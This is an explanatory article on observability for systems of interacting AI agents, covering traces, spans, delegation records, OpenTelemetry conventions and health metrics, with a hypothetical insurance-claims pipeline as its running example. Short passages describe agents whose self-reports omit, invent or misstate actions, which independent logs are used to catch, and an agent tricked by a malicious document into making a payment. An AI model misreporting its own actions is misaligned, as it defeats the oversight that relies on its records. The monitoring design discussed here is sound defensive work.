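# Observability for systems of interacting AI agents: live health views, reconstruction of failures and detection of slow degradation

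## What is observability, and why do interacting agents need it before launch?

Observability is the ability to work out what a running system is doing, and why, from the records it emits. The word came into software from control engineering, and engineers have long applied it to websites, payment networks and other programs that run across many machines. They now also apply it to systems of AI agents, which are language models that plan, use tools and pass work to one another. These systems can go badly wrong without producing an error message.

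### From control theory to software

The concept dates from 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of using variables we can measure to reconstruct those we can't, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. Kalman defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict its behaviour from then on. Its outputs are the quantities we can measure directly, such as the speed of a car. A system is observable if measuring its outputs for a finite time is enough to determine its state.

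Suppose the state of a car on a straight road is its position and speed. The car is observable from a record of its position alone, because the speed is how fast the position changes. A record of its speed alone gives the distance travelled but not the starting point, since two cars a kilometre apart can have identical speedometer readings.

A short summary by IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes an exact test for linear systems with fixed coefficients. If the state is a vector x of n numbers that changes as dx/dt = Fx, and the measurement is y = Cx, the system is observable exactly when the matrix that stacks C, CF, and so on up to CFⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. For the car, measuring position gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank 2, while measuring speed gives (0, 1) and (0, 0), which have rank 1.

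Gilbert (1963) described an unobservable system as one with modes of behaviour that no measurement of the available outputs can ascertain. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both observable and controllable. Better analysis of the same readings doesn't help with the rest, which requires another instrument.

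Software engineers use the word more loosely, since nobody can write down the state of a large program as a short vector and compute a rank. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for such records, describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings, including questions about problems that nobody foresaw. The primer says an application has proper instrumentation (code that emits records) when developers don't need to add more of it to troubleshoot an issue. That is a demanding standard, and a team can only judge whether it has met it one issue at a time, after each issue occurs.

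Monitoring is narrower than observability. An engineer picks a metric in advance, such as the number of failed bank transfers, decides what range is normal and sets an alarm for values outside it. This works well for faults that someone has thought of. Observability lets engineers answer questions nobody had in mind beforehand, such as why the system has overpaid every claim from one repair firm since Monday. The same records often serve both, and vendors sometimes use the two words interchangeably.

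### Agents and their records

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. A program that calls a language model without this loop is not an agent by their definition.

A multi-agent system has two or more agents, each able to affect what the others do or know. Several running copies of one design count as several agents, because each has its own context, the text that the model works from. In a handoff, one agent passes a task or information to another. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. In the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, four agents spent four days searching for a contact list that one of them had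 made up, after another had created an empty file with a matching name.

A hypothetical insurer, for example, uses four agents to handle claims for home repairs. The intake agent opens the claim and collects the documents. The document reader extracts names, dates and amounts from them. The assessor compares these details with the policy and decides what the insurer owes, and the payer sends the money. The system handles 10,000 claims a day and makes about 40 model calls per claim, for a total of about 400,000 calls a day, or nearly five per second around the clock.

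Telemetry is all the data that such a system emits about its own operation. It comes in a few standard forms:

| Record | What it is | Example from the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A number that a program measures repeatedly over time | The share of bank transfers that fail, minute by minute |
| Log | A time-stamped record of a single event | "14:02:07, payer: bank accepted transfer" |
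| Span | The record of one operation, with its start, end, inputs, outputs and parent operation | The document reader's extraction of the amount from one invoice |
| Trace | All the spans that belong to one task, under a shared identifier | Everything the four agents did on one claim |

Logs are the oldest of these, but they are rather weak evidence on their own because, as OpenTelemetry notes, they usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. Spans supply that context through links to their parent spans. OpenTelemetry describes a trace as a graph of spans that can cross process and network boundaries. An engineer can use a trace to follow a claim from intake to payment, provided that every agent passes on the trace identifier.

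### A wrong payment that raises no error

A customer files a claim for a kitchen leak and attaches two documents from the same plumber: a quote for $6,200, written before the work, and the final invoice for $2,600. The document reader takes the repair cost from the quote. It hands the assessor a tidy record with a claim number, a policy number, a date, an amount of $6,200 and links to both documents. The policy covers leaks, the amount is below the $10,000 limit and the customer pays the first $200, so the assessor approves $6,000. The payer sends that amount instead of the correct $2,400.

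The insurer has lost $3,600, but every chart in the operations room looks normal because nothing failed in the technical sense. Every model call returned a response, the handoffs passed their format checks, the bank accepted the transfer, and the claim took about as long as usual.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. Their example is a claims agent that passes on much the same fields as the document reader here. Structured handoffs protect well against missing information, because an empty field can stop the process, but they can't detect a valid number taken from the wrong document. The insurer can't count on the later agents to catch that mistake either. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single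 predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

### What agents change

Ordinary software can also be wrong while it reports success. In the OpenTelemetry primer's example, a web shop is never down but doesn't always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. Agents routinely fail this way because so much of their work consists of judgements that no status code covers. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run such systems, gives two examples. A scheduling agent is told to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. It cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot, though every tool call returns a success code. An expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace shows a normal path through every step. A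 trace of the order of calls is enough to find the scheduling error if someone knows the rule to check. Finding the expenses error also requires a record of what went into each step and what came out, because the fault is in the content of a decision.

Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, makes the same point about gradual decline with a hypothetical model that returns a thousand well-formed responses in a row, while their quality starts to slip around the five-hundredth. The paper is a single-author company preprint in support of Liu's own monitoring framework, but the mechanism is plausible because format checks don't test meaning.

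The state of a task is also spread across agents. In the leak claim, the document reader's context held the quote and the invoice, the assessor's context held the policy and the figure of $6,200, and the payer's context held little more than an amount and an account number. No agent could see both the invoice text and the payment. Reid and colleagues list this as a separate risk factor because no single record covers the whole task. How much it matters depends on the system's design. In the firms they consulted, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. The externally facing systems that did chain agents together often had only one active at a time and passed on the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. There is more room for it in coding tools that run several worker agents in parallel.

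Reid and colleagues point out that a multi-agent system started twice from exactly the same state may not produce the same outcome. Distributed software has always had some problems of this kind, but in the claims system variation can enter at each of 40 model calls. If one call in a thousand goes wrong, independently of the others, about 4% of claims, or some 390 a day, contain at least one bad call. An engineer who resubmits the leak claim may get the correct $2,400 ten times in a row and still not know what happened to the original.

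Finally, agents work faster than people can read. If a reviewer needed five minutes to read the trace of one claim, a single day's claims would take more than 830 hours to review, which is a day's work for about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. One person could review a random sample of 1%, which would have a 99% chance of missing any particular wrong payment. Adding reviewers helps only so much, because people who check a long stream of mostly correct outputs tend to start trusting them (automation bias). Software therefore has to do most of the first reading, although its judgements can also be wrong.

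### Three uses for the same records

A live view shows the system's current health. Of the three uses, only this one can stop a payment before the money leaves. Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that gives an idea of how useful this is. They built 32 tasks, such as updating an order after a refund request, and ran each three times. They planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. A run passed only if the final result was correct and the agent had done nothing unsafe along the way.

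With no intervention, 25% of runs passed. Repair after the end of the run raised the share with correct final results to 99%, but the pass rate only to 50%, because a later fix could not undo a harmful step. When a detector monitored the whole run and interrupted it at signs of trouble, 85.4% passed. Two more runs passed when the step that caused the fault was also identified, too few to establish a benefit.

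The detector caught all 72 faults without a false alarm, but the researchers had planted the faults themselves, so detection in a live system would probably be much worse. All the variants also shared the same monitoring, so the experiment doesn't measure what recording adds by itself. The finding about timing seems more likely to hold in live systems. A live view has to be selective, though, and mostly shows what somebody chose in advance to look for.

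Reconstruction uses the records to establish what happened in one case, in what order and why. Suppose an auditor notices the $6,000 five weeks later. The trace shows that the document reader had both documents, that the figure came from the quote, and that the assessor had links to both documents but opened neither. No metric contains this information. Reconstruction can't recover the money by itself, and it begins only when someone has a reason to look.

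Meta-monitoring is the analysis of monitoring data over weeks or months. Suppose the plumber belongs to a large chain that has redesigned its quotes to look like invoices, and branches adopt the new form one by one. The share of claims that the insurer pays from a quote rises from 0.3% to 0.9% in six weeks, or from 30 claims a day to 90. Each day looks much like the one before, so no alarm goes off, and reconstructing one claim explains only that claim. The trend shows up only in a comparison across the whole period. Meta-monitoring is also used to find faults in the monitoring. If a software update stops the payer from reporting failed transfers, the failure rate on the live view drops to zero, and the system looks healthier than it is.

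### Why recording has to start before launch

An event that nobody recorded usually can't be reconstructed later. If the insurer had kept only error codes and final payments, the auditor would learn that the system paid $6,000 on a $2,600 invoice but could not tell whether the document reader, the assessor or the payer went wrong. Engineers could start keeping the missing records that same afternoon, but only for later claims, and a rerun of the old claim may go differently because the agents' behavior is partly random. Reid and colleagues class a full record of the agents' actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs as a foundational control, meaning one that other controls depend on.

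Interacting agents also need observability before launch because detecting slow decline requires a baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare against. An insurer that starts recording in week seven will measure 0.9% of claims paid from quotes and assume that this rate is normal. Test runs before launch can only partly supply the baseline because, as Reid and colleagues warn, there is a wide gap between what current methods evaluate before deployment and what happens during it. The first weeks of real claims are therefore valuable data. Because runs vary, the baseline has to be a range over many claims rather than a single good example.

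No real system will fully meet OpenTelemetry's criterion, because no team can foresee every question, and recording everything is expensive and accumulates customers' private documents. But a bad guess about what to record is easier to correct if the team has stored spans with their inputs and outputs than if it has stored only metrics. An engineer can use the spans to compute a metric that nobody thought of at launch, for every past day they cover, but can't recover the spans from a stored metric.

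## What should each agent record, and how are the records joined?

Each agent should write a span for every model call, tool call, handoff, memory access and file access. Each span needs identifiers that link it to the rest of the task. Joining the spans is harder than choosing their fields, because agents also influence one another through queues, stored notes and shared files, which don't carry these identifiers unless an engineer adds them.

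### What goes into a span

These fields belong in every span, with token counts only where a model is involved:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Start and end time | When did this happen, and how long did it take? |
| Agent name and instance | Which copy of which agent acted? |
| Principal and delegation | For which person or body did it act, and under which instruction? |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | What exactly was running that day? |
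| Trace, span and parent identifiers | Which task does this step belong to, and what started it? |
| Input | What did the agent have to work with? |
| Output | What did it produce? |
| Tokens in and out | How much text did the model process, and at what cost? |
| Result | Did the operation succeed, fail or time out? |

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A token is a word or part of a word. Models process text in tokens, and providers usually charge by the token.

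Each agent should record its instance ID as well as its name. The insurer may run 20 copies of the document reader under one name. If one copy started up with an old prompt, its mistakes look random until an engineer groups them by instance.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, also separate the agent, which keeps its identifier across restarts, from the instance, which doesn't. Their list of fields for auditing agents requires only seven: the time, an event identifier, the delegation, the human principal, the agent, the tool and a standard verb such as read, write or share. They make the instance optional and deliberately omit prompts and document text. That suits a security audit, but an auditor with only those seven fields could not discover that the $6,200 in the leak claim came from the quote.

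Each kind of operation also needs some fields of its own:

| Operation | Fields to add | Question in the leak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered, settings, reason the response ended | Did the same model read the quote and the invoice? |
| Tool call | Tool, arguments, returned value, attempt number | Did the payer ask the bank for $6,000 once or twice? |
| Handoff | Sending and receiving instances, exact content, references to sources | What did the assessor receive, and what did the document reader leave out? |
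| Memory read or write | Key, version, text, and the span that wrote it | Did a note from an earlier claim influence this one? |
| Shared file read or write | Path and a hash of the contents | Which version did the agent read, and who wrote it? |

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Two files with the same hash almost certainly have the same contents.

The input field should hold what entered the model's context. For retrieved documents, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) records the passages that the agent received, not everything it could have looked up. In the leak claim, a list of available documents would wrongly suggest that the assessor had seen the invoice.

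The model that answers may also differ from the one the agent requested. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have a field for each, with the examples "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613" for the response. A provider can point a general name such as "gpt-4" to a newer dated version while the insurer's code stays the same, so the response field may be the only record of the change.

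### How an identifier passes from agent to agent

The usual method comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a specification from the web's main standards body. It defines a header, a line of text that travels with a web request. Its example is:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 identify the trace, the following 16 identify the caller's span, and the last two hold flags. In the claims system, the header would work like this:

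1. The intake agent's code opens the first span for the leak claim. It generates one identifier for the trace and another for the span.
2. When the intake agent hands the claim to the document reader, its code opens a handoff span and adds the header to the request. The header contains the trace identifier and the identifier of the handoff span.
3. The document reader's code copies the trace identifier and opens a span with a new identifier. It stores the identifier of the handoff span as the parent.
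4. When the document reader hands its results to the assessor, its code sends the same trace identifier with the identifier of its own handoff span. The assessor does the same for the payer.

The surrounding program does all of this without the language model, which is just as well, since a model might miscopy a 32-digit number.

Afterwards, a program gathers the spans that have the same trace identifier and places each one under its parent, forming a tree whose root is the span without a parent. Spans can arrive in any order, and the parent links show which step led to which even when clocks on different machines disagree.

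One of the flags indicates whether the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. W3C treats this as a recommendation that the receiver can ignore, but warns that the data will be fragmented if each component makes its own random decision about what to record. If each of the four agents independently kept a random 10% of claims, only one claim in 10,000 would have a complete trace, or about one a day. To get complete traces for 10% of claims, the first agent has to decide which claims all four keep.

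### The trace of one claim

The diagram below shows the main spans of the leak claim and omits most of the 40 or so model calls. Indentation shows the parent links.

```
A1  invoke_agent intake                                     14:01:12
├─ A2  execute_tool fetch_documents -> quote.pdf, invoice.pdf
└─ A3  handoff to document reader
   └─ B1  invoke_agent document reader
      ├─ B2  chat: read quote.pdf -> $6,200
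      ├─ B3  chat: read invoice.pdf -> $2,600
      ├─ B4  chat: fill in record -> $6,200 from quote.pdf
      └─ B5  handoff to assessor
         └─ C1  invoke_agent assessor
            ├─ C2  retrieval: policy -> limit $10,000, customer pays $200
            ├─ C3  chat: decide -> approve $6,000
            └─ C4  handoff to payer
               └─ D1  invoke_agent payer
                  └─ D2  execute_tool bank_transfer -> accepted  14:02:07
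```

An engineer who starts from the payment at D2 can follow the parents up to B1, the document reader's span, and then check the other steps under it. The wrong figure entered the record at B4, although the correct one was available from B3. The assessor has no span for opening either document, which suggests that it opened neither, but only if the insurer knows that the assessor's code records every document access.

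In a tree, each span has only one parent, so the tree can't show that one agent used results from several others. Suppose an insurer starts three copies of its document reader to handle 60 documents from a house fire, and the assessor waits for all three. The parent of the assessor's span can be the span of the program that started the whole group, but that doesn't show whose results the assessor used. OpenTelemetry therefore lets a span link to any number of other spans, in the same trace or in different ones. The assessor's span would have three links, one to each copy's span.

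Links show where the inputs came from, but not how much each one mattered. If the assessor's record also names the source of each amount, an engineer can trace a wrong figure to one of the three copies.

### Where the chain breaks

Many systems place work in a queue instead of sending it directly to the next agent. W3C's trace header is part of a web request, so it gets through a queue only if the sender's code copies it into the message and the receiver's code reads it. Otherwise the receiver starts work without a trace identifier.

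Software often creates a new trace identifier when a request arrives without one. Dapr, a toolkit for connecting services, does this by default, according to its *W3C trace context overview*. The default is sensible, but it hides the break, because the insurer gets two traces that each look complete, one ending with an approval and the other beginning with a payment. If every agent also records the claim number as an ordinary field, the insurer can use it to join the traces.

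Retries cause similar problems. Suppose the bank takes too long to respond and the payer sends the transfer again. If the second attempt starts a new trace, the claim's trace shows a timeout and no payment. If the code reuses the first span, the records show only one attempt, which could hide a duplicate payment. Each attempt needs its own span under the same parent, with an attempt number.

Mishra and Sharad simulated jobs with many retries and found that the records of a typical job fell into 55 pieces with no causal link between them. They gave only 60–80% of events trace identifiers and chose the other settings to strain the usual methods, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary systems. In another simulated workflow, several agents worked together but each job produced a single connected trace. Using several agents doesn't break a trace if their code passes on the identifiers.

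Records are harder to join when agents influence each other through a shared file, because the agents may never exchange a message. Suppose the document readers keep a common file of notes on how each supplier lays out its invoices. On Monday one copy writes a wrong note about the plumber's chain, and on Tuesday the other copies follow it. Nothing links Monday's trace to Tuesday's traces. The empty file in the AI Village misled other agents in much the same way.

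The fix is to record the path and hash at every read and write. A program can then link each read's span to the span of the latest write that produced the same hash. Stored memories need the same records and links, since an agent can read a note months after another agent wrote it. A link proves that the reading agent had the text available, but not that the text changed its decision. The links also depend on recording every read and write, including those an agent makes through a script.

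### Recording inside the agent's code or outside it

Most tools for observing agents record from inside the agent's program. The developer adds a library that writes a span whenever the program calls a model or a tool. The library can directly read the agent's name, its prompt version and the contents of a handoff. But if an agent runs a script that changes five files, the library may record only that the script ran successfully. The library also has to be updated as the framework it observes changes.

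*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead records agents from outside, using eBPF, a way to run small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. One program reads the agent's exchanges with the model where the agent's computer encrypts and decrypts them. Another records when a process starts, opens a file or connects to the network. AgentSight then matches the two streams by tracing which process started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and checking whether file names or commands in the response appear in those actions.

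In one test, six coding agents worked on the same project. AgentSight reduced their activity to 3,153 events, which showed that the user-interface agent and the testing agent were delaying each other by competing for locked files. Spans of model calls alone would probably have shown only slow work and retries.

On three coding tasks with a single agent, AgentSight increased the running time by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%. The paper's abstract gives the overhead as "less than 3%", which is the average of these figures, not an upper limit. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without it. The smallest difference was 0.3 seconds in 92, which could easily be ordinary variation in the model's response time. They didn't measure how much a library inside the agent's code would slow the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which approach slows the agent less.

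Recording from outside also has limits. The operating system has no field for a prompt version or a principal. It can't easily separate two agents that run in one process, and matching by time becomes less reliable when many agents act at once. The operator also needs control of the machine, which rules out agents that another company hosts.

The two approaches work best as a check on each other. Vispute and Kadam describe a design in which the agent writes its own record while three independent programs log its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. The agent can read these logs but not alter them. After each job, another program compares the two records and looks for actions that the agent left out or made up. The comparison can also catch wrong details. In their deployment, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

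### On whose authority did the agent act?

A trace shows what started an action, but not necessarily who authorised it. Suppose a claims manager asks the assessor to recheck last month's plumbing claims while the same instance is handling today's claims under a standing instruction from the claims department. Both jobs use the same policy database and payer. If a payment is wrong, the insurer will want to know which instruction led to it.

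Mishra and Sharad call each lasting grant of authority a delegation, and prove that ordinary logs and traces can't in general show which delegation an action belonged to. If no recorded field depends on the delegation, any set of two or more events can be divided between the manager's instruction and the department's in different ways without changing the records, so analyzing them can't determine which division is correct. With n events and two delegations, there are up to 2ⁿ possible divisions.

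This follows almost directly from the assumption that nobody recorded the delegation. The paper's first illustration also fails. It contrasts grouping six events by trace with grouping them by tool, but the two groupings are the same because the three events in one trace are the three that used Drive.

A later example in the paper does work. An agent reads two documents, writes a report, and then searches and posts in a chat program. Each of these five events has a different trace identifier. Grouping the events by time gives one job, by tool two, and by trace five. An investigator who knows the business could often guess which grouping is right, but recording the delegation when it happens is much more reliable.

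An ordinary session number would help but is not enough, because retries and additional agents can open several sessions under one delegation, and a flat number can't show that one agent passed part of its authority to another. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. The gateway issues an identifier for each delegation and ties that identifier to a principal whose identity the gateway has checked. If the assessor starts a helper agent, the helper's delegation names the assessor's as its parent. An investigator can then retrieve everything that happened under the manager's instruction, including the helper's work. When an action arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unknown, so that missing data isn't mistaken for an action nobody delegated.

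The gateway has to issue these identifiers because a faulty or compromised agent could otherwise attribute its actions to someone else. In a small test that produced about 70,000 events, the extra fields increased each event from 341 to 588 bytes. The delay was below 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of tool calls. If the claims system made 400,000 tool calls a day, it would produce about 99 megabytes of extra data daily. Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, expect higher overheads in full-scale use.

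The gateway covers only the tools that agents reach through it. It also records who delegated the authority for an action, but not whether the delegator intended that action. If a malicious document tricks the assessor into making a payment, the gateway correctly attributes the payment to the manager's delegation, even though the manager never wanted it.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions and their status

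Two libraries can send records in the same OpenTelemetry format and still use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are meant to prevent this by defining standard names for spans and fields. The conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agents, events and metrics.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* name the span for a model call after the operation and the model, as in "chat gpt-4". The agent conventions use "create_agent" or "invoke_agent" followed by the agent's name. Every agent span must record the operation and the model provider. The conventions require the agent's identifier, name and version only when they apply or are available, and recommend token counts.

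Recording prompts, responses and system instructions is opt-in, mainly because they may contain private data. An insurer that installed a library with these defaults would get the timings and token counts for the leak claim, but not the $6,200 or the text of the quote. To find the error, it would have to turn on content capture, within the legal limits on what it may keep.

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development" and says libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old names by default. A later version added an operation for invoking a workflow and separate definitions for remote agents and agents in the same process. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, dates the separate definitions to version 1.41.

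OpenTelemetry's *Moved* page now directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. According to the post, the conventions also cover planning and memory operations and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools, and provide for passing W3C trace identifiers across MCP calls.

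OpenTelemetry's fields for creating and invoking an agent don't cover the prompt version, the principal or the receiver of a handoff. Developers fill such gaps themselves. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, an unofficial extension, adds fields such as `gen_ai.agent.handoff.status`. These share the official prefix, so a reader could easily mistake them for official fields. PlexusOne also records workflows as `gen_ai.agent.workflow`, while the official operation is `invoke_workflow`. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, requires a conversation identifier and an agent name on every agent span, although OpenTelemetry asks for them only when available.

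A team can still use the conventions now. It should record which version each library emits and translate the field names into its own fixed list when the data arrives. Otherwise, an upgrade to one agent's library can leave a chart empty while the agent works normally.

### Are traces enough, or should agents record their reasons?

The trace of the leak claim shows that the document reader used the quote. It may not show whether the model misidentified the quote as an invoice, or identified it correctly but treated the quoted price as covered by the policy. The insurer would correct the first error by improving how the agent identifies documents, and the second by changing the agent's instructions.

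Vispute and Kadam, engineers at Oracle, want agents to record their reasons in fixed fields at every step. The agent states its intent (why it chose the action), its observation (what it concluded from the result) and its inference (what it will do differently). It also numbers each version of its plan and finishes with a verdict that lists the supporting steps and the explanations it rejected.

In the running example, an agent investigates failed connections to a database. It finds the network names healthy, then checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections. One of three machines has no listener. The agent records this as the reason for replacing its plan, examines that machine and finds that it ran out of memory.

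Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably recover such records from a trace. Two runs can contain identical tool calls made for different reasons. One agent may check the listeners because they come next on its list, and another because it recognised an error code. The model's response may not mention the reason, or may word it differently each time. This matters most for questions about thousands of jobs, such as how often the agent changes its plan after the first step. Vispute and Kadam compare the problem to storing customer addresses in free-text notes instead of in separate columns for street, city and postcode.

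The argument for relying on traces is that the full text of the responses often already contains the reasons. An engineer can have a language model extract them later, even to answer questions nobody had thought of when the agents ran. Vispute and Kadam accept that this is possible, and that a team could add its own fields for reasons to ordinary spans, but they dispute that the results would be consistent enough to compare across many runs.

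Fixed fields also have drawbacks. The agent has to generate extra text at every step, and asking for reasons in its prompt may change how it behaves. Vispute and Kadam say that this often improves the agent's answers, but they give no measurements and their evaluation is still under way. The agent also writes the reasons itself, and they may not be truthful. Independent logs can confirm that an agent ran a network check, but not that it did so to rule out a network fault, as it claimed.

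For most steps, full inputs and outputs are probably enough. Fixed fields seem most useful where an agent chooses between sources or commits money, and where a program can check the entry. The document reader could record the type of document that supplied each amount and list any other documents with a different amount. The record for the leak claim would then show "quote" as the source of the $6,200 and the invoice as a conflicting document. A rule could stop such a claim before payment, and a query could calculate the share of claims paid from quotes each week. As long as the document reader identified the documents correctly, the insurer would notice the rise from 0.3% to 0.9% without rereading any of them.

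## What should a live view of system health show?

A live view should show whether tasks finish on time, correctly and at a normal cost, and whether the people who review doubtful cases can keep up. The standard charts for online services cover speed and outright failures well, but agents need additional ones because an incorrect $6,000 payment looks the same as a correct one on the standard charts.

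### The four standard signals

*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, recommends monitoring four signals for any service that people use: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (the rate of failed requests) and saturation (how full the system is).

The insurer should measure latency for whole claims as well as for single model calls, since the customer waits for the whole claim. Google advises tracking the latency of failed requests separately from that of successful ones. If the policy database goes down and the assessor gives up on every claim after two seconds, a combined chart would show latency falling. A system that really is fast may be less accurate. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested models on 555 tasks in customer-management software. The model with the lowest average latency got 64%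 of tasks right, while the most accurate model got 84%.

A live view should show traffic in two charts, one for claims and one for model calls. The claims system normally receives about 417 claims and makes about 16,700 model calls an hour. If the calls double while the claims stay level, the agents are probably repeating work.

Google's definition of errors includes explicit failures, responses that break a stated limit such as a time limit, and responses that report success but have the wrong content. Software can easily count the first two. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates security incidents, reports that 0.46% of model responses had an invalid format and that 0.38% of more than 236,000 jobs failed even after retries. Both rates are low, but neither measures how many investigations reached the wrong conclusion.

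Saturation covers the model provider's limits on calls, how full each agent's context is, and the reviewers' working hours. Many systems slow down well before they are full, so Google treats rising latency as an early sign of saturation. In the claims system, the reviewers may well run out of time before the computers reach capacity.

### Why averages hide trouble

Suppose 99% of model calls take one second and the other 1% take 30 seconds. The average call takes about 1.3 seconds, which looks healthy. But each claim needs 40 calls in sequence, and the chance that all 40 are fast is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so 33% of claims include at least one slow call.

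Averages are no better for whole claims. Model calls take 40 seconds per claim when none is slow, 69 seconds when one is and 98 seconds when two are. The average is about 52 seconds, which doesn't match any actual claim.

Percentiles describe the spread better. The overview *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is the time at position qN, rounded up, in a list of N completion times sorted from shortest to longest. For 10,000 claims, the 95th percentile (q = 0.95) is the 9,500th time in the list. In this example the median, or 50th percentile, is 40 seconds and the 95th percentile is 98 seconds, so half the claims finish within 40 seconds and at least 5% take more than twice that long.

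Google warns that the 99th-percentile response time of one component can easily become the median response time of a service that depends on several. If a service makes its calls in sequence and each has a 1% chance of being slow, about half of requests will include a slow call when each request needs 69 calls. Agents can get into that range. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve a single issue.

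The 33% figure assumes that slow calls occur independently. If they cluster because the model provider is slow for ten minutes, fewer claims are affected, but each is delayed much more. Percentiles for the whole day could hide this, so the view should also compute them over short periods. Google suggests the 99th percentile over one minute. That works for the insurer's model calls, which number about 280 a minute, but only seven claims arrive in a minute, and the 99th percentile of seven claims is the slowest one.

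Percentiles also can't be averaged across agents or hours. Google solves this by counting how many requests fall into each range of response times, with each boundary about three times the last. For claims, the ranges could be 10 to 30 seconds, 30 to 100 seconds, and so on. Counts from different machines can be added together, and a program can estimate any percentile from the totals.

### Signals specific to agents

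These signals cover what the standard four miss:

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled correctness | Wrong results behind normal response codes | A small sample misses rare errors |
| Rejected handoffs | Agents that expect different formats, often after an update | An agent that accepts everything never rejects a bad handoff |
| Repeated tool calls | An agent stuck in a loop | Some repeats are sensible, such as asking again whether a transfer has cleared |
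| Cost per task | Loops, overlong contexts, needless model calls | An agent that skips work looks cheap |
| Escalations to people | Cases the agents can't settle | The rate also falls when agents wrongly stop asking for help |
| Age of the oldest case awaiting review | Reviewers who can't keep up | Reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less carefully |
| Graph of which agents call which | New, missing or circular routes | Influence through shared files doesn't appear |

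Sampled correctness comes closest to measuring what the insurer cares about, but it is slow to reveal changes. Suppose that the agents handle 50 of the 10,000 daily claims wrongly and that reviewers check a random 100. On about six days in ten, the sample would contain no errors. If the error rate doubled overnight, the next day's sample would still have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. Over 30 days, the reviewers would check 3,000 claims and usually find between 8 and 23 errors, which is enough to estimate the error rate roughly but not to notice a problem that lasts one afternoon. An LLM judge (a language model that scores the agents' work) could check every claim, but its own mistakes would affect the chart.

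The result also depends on what the checker counts as correct. Huo and colleagues point out that one request can have several acceptable responses, so comparing each response with a single stored answer would raise false alarms. But a check that covers only the final reply is too lenient. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, measured success fell as the benchmark added checks on the agent's actions, their order and the final state of the data. In the leak claim, a polite and accurate message saying that the insurer had paid $6,000 would pass a check of the reply alone. The chart should therefore show which check it uses.

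Repeated tool calls are easier to count. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands an instruction at its first step, and nobody notices until it falls into an endless loop. A rule could stop any task in which an agent calls the same tool with the same arguments five times. An agent that changes one word of its search each time would not trigger this rule, so the insurer also needs a limit on total calls. The right limit depends on the model. Average tool calls per task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* ranged from 2.09 for one model to 7.68 for another, so a limit that suits the first would interrupt much of the second's normal work.

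Cost per task varies widely even when nothing is wrong. Across 90,000 incidents, Microsoft's security agent had a median token cost of $2.04 per investigation, but the most expensive 5% cost at least $7.82 each. A live view should show the median and the 95th percentile on the same chart. *AI Agent Systems* also recommends cost per successful completion. If one version of the document reader costs 20 cents a claim and gets 95% right, each correct claim costs 21 cents. If another version costs 18 cents a claim and gets 80% right, each correct claim costs 22.5 cents, before counting any wrong payments.

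A rising escalation rate can mean that the agents have got worse or that the work has got harder. In *AIVV* (2026), which uses language models to check the behaviour of autonomous machines, a mathematical filter escalated about 5% of samples in normal conditions and about 50% during a complex mission. Other models handled those escalations in seconds. At an insurer where people handle escalations, the same change would mean reviewing 5,000 claims a day instead of 500. The view should break down escalations by type of claim, so that a storm that brings in hundreds of difficult roof claims doesn't look like a fault in the agent that assesses them.

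A program can draw the graph of agents from the parent links between spans. A new line directly from the document reader to the payer would mean that some claims are bypassing the assessor, which charts of speed or cost would not make obvious.

### Targets and burn rates

Nobody can watch all these charts continuously, and Google says its teams take care not to require anyone to stare at a screen. Software has to determine when to call a person, and it needs a target to do so.

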